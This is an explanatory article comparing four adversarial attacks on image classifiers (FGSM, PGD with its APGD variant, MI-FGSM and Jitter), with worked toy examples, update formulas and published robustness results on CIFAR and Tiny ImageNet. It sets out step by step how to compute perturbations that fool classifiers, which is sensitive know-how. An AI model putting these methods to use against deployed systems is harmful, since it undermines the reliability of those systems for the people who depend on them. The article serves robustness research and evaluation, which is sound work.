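# FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and Jitter: how four attacks on image classifiers compare in success rate, cost and transfer

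## What is being compared when two attacks on a classifier are compared?

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it but a person would not. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the standard example, a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original correctly, but when faint computed noise was added, it labelled the image "gibbon" with high confidence.

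FGSM (the Fast Gradient Sign Method), PGD (Projected Gradient Descent), MI-FGSM (the Momentum Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method) and Jitter are four methods, called attacks, for computing such noise. Papers often print results for several of them in one table. Reading the table as a ranking can mislead, partly because FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM differ from one another in one component and Jitter differs from them in another, and partly because a success percentage depends heavily on which images count toward it.

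### From an image to a loss

A classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. It takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_C for C classes, and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

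$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss depends on just one of those probabilities, the one for the true class y:

$$\mathrm{CE}(z, y) = -\log p_y$$

For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the true class has logit 2 and 2.41 if it has logit 0. The loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident and correct, and it has no upper limit when the classifier is confident and wrong.

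Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights. The software works out the direction of each adjustment by computing a gradient, which is a list of how fast the loss would change if each weight alone moved a little. The same software can compute a gradient with respect to the image, with one number for each pixel value. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Each gradient takes one forward pass (from image to loss) and one backward pass (from loss back to pixels), and these passes are the usual unit for measuring how much computation an attack needs.

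### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

With no limit on the change, an attacker could simply replace the panda with a gibbon. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε, under the L∞ norm, which means the largest change to any single pixel value. The permitted images are those x′ with

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x'_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

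A common budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets an attack change each value by up to eight levels, for example from 100 to anywhere between 92 and 108. The norm does not limit how many values change, so an attack can shift all of them by the full eight levels.

Budgets can differ fourfold between papers. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Jitter, used 8/255. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used 0.031, which is 8/255 written as a rounded decimal. But *DD-RobustBench* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2024) used 2/255 for its tests on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. You can infer very little about an attack's success rate at 8/255 from its success rate at 2/255.

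An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it succeeds only if the classifier returns a label the attacker chose beforehand. The attacks compared here are untargeted unless stated otherwise.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Gradient-based attacks need only the architecture and the weights, so "white-box attack" in this field usually means an attack computed with the gradients of the model it is meant to fool. An attacker without those gradients can compute the images on a different model, called the surrogate, and try them on the target. This often works because an image that fools one model frequently fools another, which is called transfer.

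The model under attack matters too. An undefended model is one whose developers trained it in the ordinary way. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model their correct labels. Written out, it is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

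The inner part is an attack that searches for the permitted perturbation δ with the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the weights θ so that the loss is low even for this perturbation. In practice, developers approximate the inner maximum with a few steps of PGD or a similar method, so the attack is also part of the defence.

NIST lists two drawbacks of adversarial training, lower accuracy on unmodified images and more computation during training. The protection is also partial. Cui and colleagues report that a standard adversarially trained model for CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, classified 86.82% of unmodified images correctly and 52.87% under a 20-step PGD attack. Partial protection is useful for comparing attacks, because two attacks that both fool a model on nearly every image can't differ much in success rate.

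### An attack is a loss plus an update rule

With the budget fixed, the attacker searches the permitted images for one on which some loss is as high as possible. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, states the same problem with the sign reversed, as minimising a loss under a constraint. In both versions, the attacker chooses a loss and an update rule, which is the procedure for optimising that loss.

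| Attack | Loss it normally raises | Update rule |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Cross-entropy | One step that uses the whole budget |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | Many small steps, each pulled back inside the budget, usually from a random start |
| MI-FGSM | Cross-entropy | Many small steps that follow an accumulated gradient |
| Jitter | Distance between noisy, rescaled probabilities and the true label | Borrowed: a PGD-type rule |

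FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM are three ways of increasing the same loss, while Jitter uses a different loss. Comparing PGD with MI-FGSM therefore tests the update rule, provided that both use cross-entropy, and comparing PGD with Jitter tests the loss, provided that both take the same steps. MI-FGSM and Jitter differ in both components, so comparing them cannot show which one made the difference. They are not true alternatives, because MI-FGSM's update rule can also be run on Jitter's loss.

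The best evidence on how much the loss matters on its own comes from Schwinn and colleagues. They ran 100 iterations of APGD (Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size during the run) with four different losses against 19 CIFAR-10 models trained in some way to resist attacks. Although the update rule stayed the same, the effect of changing the loss depended heavily on the model. On a model by Jin and Rinard, 52.33% of the test images were still classified correctly after the attack with cross-entropy, compared with 7.54% after the attack with Jitter. On another model, the two figures were 46.12% and 46.01%. Jitter had a small advantage because its noise level was tuned for each model on 100 images, while cross-entropy has no such setting, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points.

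Implementations of the same attack can also use different losses. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close their perturbations came in size to the smallest that any attack in the benchmark had found, with 100% as the best score. On ImageNet under the L∞ norm, the APGD in one software library scored 97%, while the APGD from its inventors' own code scored 39.1%. The library's default loss was based on differences between logits, while the inventors' code used cross-entropy. The benchmark did not separate the effect of the loss from that of other differences between the two programs, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

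With Jitter, by contrast, the update rule varies. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes Jitter through its loss, notes that an attacker can apply it iteratively, and uses five iterations per image, whereas the original experiments used 100. Comparing the two sets of results therefore means comparing step counts at least as much as anything else.

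### What the success rate leaves out

Three measures recur in this literature. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The transfer rate is the attack success rate on a target model whose gradients the attacker did not use. The attack success rate and the transfer rate both depend on which images are counted as attacked.

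Suppose a model correctly classifies 6,000 of 10,000 test images (60%) before an attack and 2,700 (27%, its robust accuracy) under attack. Assuming that no wrong answer became right, the attack turned 3,300 correct answers into wrong ones. That is a success rate of 55% on the 6,000 images the model first classified correctly. But the model is now wrong on 7,300 of all 10,000 images, and some authors call this 73% error rate the success rate.

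Cinà and colleagues are among those who count over the whole test set, so their success rate is exactly one minus the robust accuracy. This convention is consistent, but it means that an attack with a budget of zero, which changes nothing, has a success rate of 40% on the model above. The model had already misclassified those images before the attack.

For two attacks on the same model, the choice of denominator changes the size of the gap between them but not their order. A stronger attack that cut robust accuracy from 27% to 24% would raise the error rate under attack from 73% to 76%, and the share of correct answers flipped from 55% to 60%. Across models, even the order can change. A second model with 40% clean accuracy and 20% robust accuracy would have a higher error rate under attack than the first (80% against 73%), but the attack would have flipped a smaller share of its correct answers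 (50% against 55%). Which model is more vulnerable depends on whether you want to know how often it is wrong under attack or how often the attack flips a correct answer. When clean accuracy is high, the two measures are nearly equal and the choice can be ignored, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet is often too low for that.

Transfer rates are worse, because two models are now involved and each has its own errors. Keep the first model as the surrogate, with its 6,000 correct answers and 3,300 successful attacks. Add a target model that classifies 6,200 of the clean images correctly, and let the two models agree on the right answer for 5,000. Now show the target the images computed on the surrogate. With invented but plausible numbers, the transfer rate could be any of these:

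| Images counted | How many | Target model wrong | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 10,000 | 5,600 | 56% |
| Those both models classify correctly when clean | 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% |
| Of those 5,000, the ones that fooled the surrogate | 2,500 | 1,100 | 44% |

The attack is the same in every row. The 56% includes 3,800 images that the target already misclassified before the attack. The 30% excludes those images and is the fairest general measure of the perturbation's effect. The 44% is a narrower measure of how likely an image that worked on the surrogate is to work on another model.

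That narrower question can mislead anyone comparing attacks, because the set of images counted depends on the attack. Suppose a weaker attack fools the surrogate on only 1,000 of the 5,000 shared images, and 600 of those also fool the target. Its rate is 60%, higher than the stronger attack's 44%, because only the easy images are counted. If another 200 of its images fool the target without having fooled the surrogate, its rate over all 5,000 is 800, or 16%, just over half of the stronger attack's 30%.

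### CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

Most of the relevant comparisons use two collections of small colour photographs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32×32 pixels, split evenly among 100 classes. Tiny ImageNet is a cut-down version of ImageNet, with 200 classes and images of 64×64 pixels. Wu and colleagues give its size as 100,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. Cui and colleagues mention only the training images and 50 validation images per class, so it is worth checking whether a paper reports accuracy on the validation set or the test set.

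Having more classes gives an untargeted attack more wrong labels to reach, 199 on Tiny ImageNet compared with nine on CIFAR-10, and more of those labels tend to be close to the correct one. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for maple, oak and willow trees, and a small change should be enough to push a picture of one into another. Fine distinctions also lower clean accuracy, which widens the gap between the different success rates. Running a targeted attack towards every wrong class in turn usually beats a single untargeted run, as Schwinn and colleagues point out, but it becomes impractical with many classes. It takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 199 on Tiny ImageNet.

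Resolution matters because the L∞ budget applies to each pixel value separately. A CIFAR-100 image consists of 32×32×3 = 3,072 values and a Tiny ImageNet image of 12,288. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each value's change times its gradient gᵢ, so the most that a budget of ε can buy is

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

With four times as many terms of the same size, the same 8/255 would raise the loss by four times as much. The terms are probably not the same size, since a network that reads larger images can spread its sensitivity over more pixels, which may make each gᵢ smaller. There is good reason to expect resolution to matter, but the size of its effect is much less certain. Comparing the two datasets directly will not isolate this effect, because the class count and the photographs change along with the resolution.

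Some experiments change the resolution on purpose. Cui and colleagues shrank their Tiny ImageNet images to 32×32 before training and attacking, so their figures are for 200 classes at CIFAR's resolution and should not appear in the same column as results at 64×64.

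## How do FGSM and PGD find a perturbation?

FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient of the loss, which is only reliable close to the image where it was computed. The perturbation budget usually allows larger changes than that. FGSM uses the full budget in one step along a single gradient, while PGD takes small steps and computes a new gradient before each one.

A made-up loss with only two pixels is enough to show what can go wrong. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to the two pixels, each between −1 and 1 (so ε = 1), and let J be the loss relative to the clean image:

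$$J = \delta_1 + 0.5\,\delta_2 - 2\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

The clean image is at (0, 0), where J = 0. The gradient at any point is (1 − 2δ₂, 0.5 − 2δ₁), so the best direction to change each pixel depends on how much the other has changed. Within the permitted square, J has its highest value, 2.5, at the corner (1, −1) and a lower peak of 1.5 at the opposite corner, (−1, 1).

### FGSM: one step that uses the whole budget

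Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM from the same linear approximation that gave the earlier estimate for the effect of resolution:

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. Suppose that this were exact. The L∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. With sign(g) standing for +1, −1 or 0, the attack is

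$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The size of gᵢ doesn't affect how far a pixel value moves. A value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient, because the L∞ norm limits each pixel value's change separately. If the limit were on the sum of squared changes instead, the best step would be proportional to the gradient.

In the toy example, the gradient at the clean image is (1, 0.5). Both signs are positive, so FGSM moves the image to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.5 there, but the true loss is 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is lower than before the attack, so the classifier does better on the perturbed image than on the clean one.

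The product term causes the problem. The gradient for the second pixel is 0.5 − 2δ₁, which turns negative once δ₁ passes 0.25, but FGSM doesn't recompute it. A smaller budget would have helped. If both pixels move up by t, the loss is 1.5t − 2t², which peaks at about 0.28 when t = 0.375 and falls back to zero at t = 0.75. How well an FGSM step works therefore depends on how much the gradient changes within the budget.

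### Why one step works at all

FGSM does better on real classifiers than on the toy loss. It worked very well on them from the start, and Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why.

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights w. A perturbation η changes the score by the sum of each weight times the change in its pixel value. If each value can change by at most ε, the score increases most when η = ε sign(w). With n pixel values and weights of average magnitude m, the increase is εmn, which grows in proportion to n. For a CIFAR-100-sized image, with n = 3,072, m = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the score increases by about 9.6.

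Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If the weights are all of equal size, the typical change is εm√n, or about 0.17 in this example, compared with 9.6 when each input's change has the same sign as its weight.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common neural networks, though nonlinear, are linear enough that a fast attack designed for a linear model should also work on them. Their reason was that designers deliberately choose near-linear components to make training easier. One example is the ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

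The first FGSM experiments used MNIST, 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. A shallow linear classifier with a softmax output mislabelled 99.9% of the FGSM images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, mislabelled 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of the FGSM images at ε = 0.1.

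These figures are not comparable with modern results at 8/255. The MNIST budget is about eight times as large. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the digits. They preprocessed the CIFAR-10 images, so the budget of 0.1 is not on the usual 0 to 1 scale.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a two-class linear classifier. The loss depends on the image only through a single linear score and always rises as the true class's score falls, so no perturbation in the box raises the loss more than the signed step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

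"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports a control experiment in which maxout networks were trained on digits with random noise of ±ε in every pixel. The noise barely helped, as FGSM still produced an error rate of 86.2%. Training on FGSM images cut the error rate against FGSM to 17.9%, although this kind of training can fail badly against stronger attacks.

The linear view also suggests why adversarial examples transfer. If networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a direction that raises the loss of one should raise the loss of the others. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and classified them with two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network, whose units respond only near particular stored points. When both the maxout network and the softmax classifier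 were wrong, they gave the same class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of transfer but not all of it.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the underlying assumption more directly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the straight line from a clean image to its FGSM version divides into segments on which the network is exactly linear. If the linear explanation held strictly, there would be only one segment. The paper finds that the line crosses many, and tends to cross more than a line in a random direction. It considers the linear explanation falsified by this result.

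Strict linearity does look untenable after this result as an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. It is less clear that the result counts against FGSM as an attack. FGSM can still work if the slopes change, as long as most of the important signs stay the same until the end of the step. A line can cross a hundred pieces with slightly different slopes without many signs changing. FGSM goes wrong on the toy loss because a sign changes a quarter of the way along the step.

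### I-FGSM: computing the gradient again

The obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and look again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the "basic iterative method", and later papers call it BIM or I-FGSM. It starts at the clean image and repeats a small FGSM step:

$$x^{0} = x, \qquad x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

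Clip resets any pixel value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Without it, repeated steps would push the perturbation over the budget.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to one level out of 255 and chose the number of steps as the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. When ε is eight levels, this gives ten steps, and a pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after eight.

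On the toy loss, steps of 0.25 give the following path:

| Step | Position (δ₁, δ₂) | J | Gradient at this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | (0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.375 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 3 | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 | (1, −1) |
| 4 | (1, −0.25) | 1.375 | (1.5, −1.5) |
| 5 | (1, −0.5) | 1.75 | (2, −1.5) |
| 6 | (1, −0.75) | 2.125 | (2.5, −1.5) |
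| 7 | (1, −1) | 2.5 | (3, −1.5) |

PGD's first step is in the same direction as FGSM's. After that step, the gradient for the second pixel is exactly zero, so the pixel stays unchanged for one step and then moves in the opposite direction. From the fifth step onwards, the gradient still points towards larger δ₁, but clipping keeps δ₁ at 1. At (1, −1), both parts of the gradient point out of the square, so the perturbation stops changing. PGD reaches a loss of 2.5 using seven gradients, compared with −0.5 using one gradient for FGSM.

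Kurakin and colleagues also found the iterative attack stronger than FGSM on ImageNet, except at very large budgets. They attributed this to its finer perturbations, which confuse the classifier without destroying the image. Finer perturbations can also be more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the classifier on the cropped photographs. FGSM's images were the most likely to remain adversarial, as Wiyatno and colleagues note in their review. The least robust images came from an iterative attack that targets the class the model considers least likely.

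### PGD: random starts, projection and restarts

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed the same procedure in a more general setting. They treated the attack as an approximate solution to the inner maximum in adversarial training, and used projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints. The update is

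$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

where Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. For most constraints this takes some geometry. For the L∞ budget it is just the clipping in I-FGSM, because each pixel value has its own range. The word "descent" can confuse, given that the attack climbs. Climbing the loss is the same thing as descending on its negative.

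Mądry and colleagues printed the PGD formula with the gradient at the original image x instead of the current image xᵗ. If the attack followed this formula literally, every step would go in the same direction, and with enough steps it would end at the FGSM corner. This is almost certainly a notation error, since PGD does much better than FGSM in the paper's results. Later papers, such as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), print the update with the gradient at the current image.

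If the update is the same as in I-FGSM, the practical difference is where the attack begins. A full PGD run with restarts goes like this:

1. Draw a random number between −ε and ε for every pixel value, add it to the clean image and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project back into the budget and the valid range.
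5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Return to step 1 with new random numbers, as often as the computing budget allows. The attack succeeds on an image if any of the runs does.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett et al., 2025) uses the name PGD for an attack that starts at the clean image, which is the same as I-FGSM. A table entry that reads "PGD-20" therefore gives the number of steps but not necessarily the starting point.

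On the toy loss, a random start can leave the attack stuck at a corner that doesn't have the highest loss. Suppose the attack starts at (−0.5, 0.5), where J = 0.25 and the gradient is (0, 1.5). With steps of 0.25, it moves to (−0.5, 0.75), then (−0.75, 1), then (−1, 1), where J = 1.5. Both components of the gradient now point out of the square, so the attack stays there. The corner with the higher loss is across the square, and the attack would have to pass through lower losses to reach it.

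The starting point can determine whether the attack succeeds. If the classifier's answer changes only where J is above 2, the run that began at the clean image finds an adversarial example, but the run that began at (−0.5, 0.5) finds none, which makes the image look safe.

With very small steps, every starting point with δ₂ below δ₁ + 0.25 leads to the higher corner, and every point above that line leads to the lower one. The region below the line covers about 62% of the square, so a single random start misses the higher corner about 38% of the time. That is worse than starting from the clean image, which always finds the higher corner here. But five random starts all miss it less than 1% of the time. Random starts help because repeated runs can give different results, while every run from the clean image gives the same one.

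*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that three random starts per image increased the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but did not change which of the compared models was more vulnerable. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) suggests choosing the loss and the step size with a single start, then adding as many restarts as the available computation allows.

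### How much does the starting point matter?

In the toy example, the two peaks differ in height by a full unit. If the peaks of real loss surfaces differed as much, the result of PGD would depend heavily on where it started. Mądry and colleagues tested whether they do.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising, and plotted the final losses. For every image shown, the losses clustered narrowly with no outliers on both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, though they were much lower on the latter.

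The runs found different peaks. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them, just as the toy loss dips between its two corners. So the loss seems to have a great many separate peaks of nearly equal height, and it hardly matters which one the attack reaches.

Mądry and colleagues therefore described PGD as a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks, which use only gradients of the loss. They conjectured that if PGD from many starting points never finds a much higher peak, no other gradient-based attack will either, so a model that resists PGD should resist them all. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, but claimed that these would be hard to find with gradients.

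To test the idea, models were trained on PGD images and then attacked in several ways. The table gives their robust accuracy on the test set. "CW" is PGD run on the Carlini-Wagner loss, which measures the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
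| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |
| CW, 40 steps (MNIST) or 30 steps (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 46.8% |

No attack in the table beats PGD at its strongest setting, which fits the conjecture. This is not a very demanding test, though, because the main rival is PGD with a different loss. The MNIST results also fit slightly less well. Increasing the number of starts from one to 20 lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so the starting point decided the outcome for nearly 3% of images. Mądry and colleagues observed that the final losses clustered more tightly on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

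The crack becomes much wider on other models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, examined defences that add a penalty on the logits during training. One of them, logit squeezing, keeps the logits small. Another, clean logit pairing, encourages similar logits for different clean images. Mosbach and colleagues first ran PGD on MNIST with common settings, 40 steps of 0.01, and then with 200 steps of about 0.2, all within a budget of 0.3. These are the robust accuracies on 1,000 test images:

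| Training method | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Logit squeezing appears to work fairly well in the first column only because PGD missed adversarial examples that it later found with a larger step and a lucky start. For the model with clean logit pairing, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the losses from 10,000 starts on single images. They marked a loss of −ln(0.1), about 2.3, as the threshold for certain success, because above it the true class has a probability below 0.1 and one of the nine other digits must have more. On some images, only a few of the starts passed this threshold.

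Accuracy fell similarly on Tiny ImageNet, where Mosbach and colleagues used targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. More steps, larger steps and 100 starts reduced the accuracy of one model, supplied by the inventors of logit pairing, from 31.8% to 3.6%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained model fell from 25.5% to 16.3%, and the restarts accounted for about three points of that drop.

Whether different random starts lead to peaks of similar height therefore depends on the model. They usually do on recent adversarially trained models. Doldo and colleagues attacked seven robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models with up to 500 PGD steps per image, and compared a single run with one that jumped to a new random start whenever it got stuck. The jumps never lowered robust accuracy by more than 0.34 points. The attack hardly ever jumped on two of the models, but the gain was also small on the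 other five. By contrast, a penalty on the logits can make the loss surface so jagged that most starts end on a minor peak. This is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer help the attacker find them.

Clustered losses also don't prove that the attack is universal. Agreement between many runs shows that the method is consistent, but not that the runs came near the maximum loss, because an attack that failed in the same way from every start would produce an equally tight cluster.

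For the same reason, a flat loss curve is weak evidence. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded complete PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per model, using small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. The loss levelled off within 20 steps, but the average loss curves looked much alike on adversarially trained models whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the first wrong label distinguished the models better.

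### APGD: a step size that changes during the run

All the toy runs so far used steps of 0.25. With steps of 1 from the clean image, PGD goes to (1, 1), where both gradient signs are negative, so the next step takes it back to (0, 0). The gradient there is the same as before, so PGD repeats these two moves forever. The loss alternates between 0 and −0.5, and taking more steps doesn't help.

Doldo and colleagues found such cycles in real classifiers. In plain PGD with a fixed step size, the next step depends only on the current image, so if the attack ever returns to exactly the same image, it repeats the same steps from then on. Doldo and colleagues saw this mostly at the edge of the box, where the gradient points outwards and the projection brings the image back. The attack then alternates between two points on either side of the best one. In one run against a CIFAR-10 model, it entered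 a cycle of two images after 845 steps, and in another it entered a cycle of four after 934 steps.

Choosing a very small step does not solve the problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss flattens out after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, and that such small steps do not give better results in the end. They also criticised the usual form of PGD for not adapting to the total number of steps or to whether the loss is rising.

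Their alternative is APGD. The attacker chooses only the number of steps, and the algorithm sets the step size as follows.

The attack begins with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole box in one move, and can halve it at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, which leaves a long period of exploration at the start and makes the checks more frequent later. The attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After each halving, it continues with the smaller step from the image that gave the highest loss so far.

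The update also contains a momentum term, which carries over part of the previous movement:

$$z = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha_t\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{t},y))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + 0.75\,(z - x^{t}) + 0.25\,(x^{t} - x^{t-1})\big)$$

Here z is the point an ordinary PGD step would reach. The momentum is based on the last change of position, whereas MI-FGSM accumulates gradients.

Halving the step size can find one that works without anyone knowing it in advance. The toy loss shows this when the attack starts from the clean image and runs without momentum. Steps of 2 send the attack back and forth between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the loss is −0.5 and −3.5 respectively. By the checkpoint, too few of these steps have raised the loss, so the step size drops to 1 and the attack returns to its best point, which is still the clean image. It then enters the cycle between (0, 0) and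 (1, 1). At the next checkpoint the step size drops to 0.5, and the attack goes through (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (1, −0.5) to the best corner, (1, −1).

With the momentum term, the attack never completes the first cycle and reaches (1, −1) on its fifth step without halving the step size. But even the full algorithm still ends at the lower corner, (−1, 1), when it starts at (−0.5, 0.5). APGD's result therefore depends much less on the step size, but it still depends on the starting point.

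Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. When all the attacks used cross-entropy, APGD did better than the best PGD version on 32 of the 43 models, even though the best version could differ from model to model. But the average gain was small. APGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the strongest single version of PGD. APGD's main benefit is that the attacker doesn't have to search for a good step size on each new model.

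Doldo and colleagues dispute even that. They report that plain PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 is often stronger than APGD, by 7 to 12 points on four of their seven CIFAR models. On the other three, the two attacks were within about 1.2 points of each other. One of the four large gaps is hard to believe. For a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, they give a robust accuracy of 69.35% under APGD with five starts of 100 steps each. Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% on the same model, with the same loss and budget, using a single run of 100 steps. Four extra starts cannot make an attack almost eight points weaker, so something probably went wrong when Doldo and colleagues ran APGD, which casts doubt on the other three large gaps.

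Adapting the step size does not fix a loss whose gradients are useless. A CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues still classified 89.48% of the test images correctly under Croce and Hein's APGD with cross-entropy, but none under a targeted version of APGD with a loss based on differences between logits.

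## What does momentum add in MI-FGSM?

I-FGSM and PGD choose each step from the newest gradient alone. This works well against the model used to compute the gradients, but the resulting images often fail to fool other models. MI-FGSM keeps a running total of the gradients it has computed and follows that total. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (CVPR 2018). They took the idea from numerical optimisation, where momentum helps a search get past small humps and through narrow valleys.

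### The algorithm

The attacker chooses the budget ε, the number of steps T and the decay factor μ. The step size is then α = ε/T. The attack starts at the clean image with an accumulated gradient g⁰ of zero, and repeats the following T times:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image.
2. Divide this gradient by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
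3. Multiply the accumulated gradient by μ and add the normalised gradient to it.
4. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the sign of its accumulated gradient.

Written out, steps 1 to 3 and step 4 are

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{t},y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^{t},y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})$$

T steps of ε/T can't add up to more than ε, so the attack stays within the budget and only has to clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. A gradient from k steps ago counts μᵏ times as much as the newest one. With μ = 1 all gradients count equally, and with μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM. Each step needs one new gradient, as in I-FGSM, so momentum adds almost no computation.

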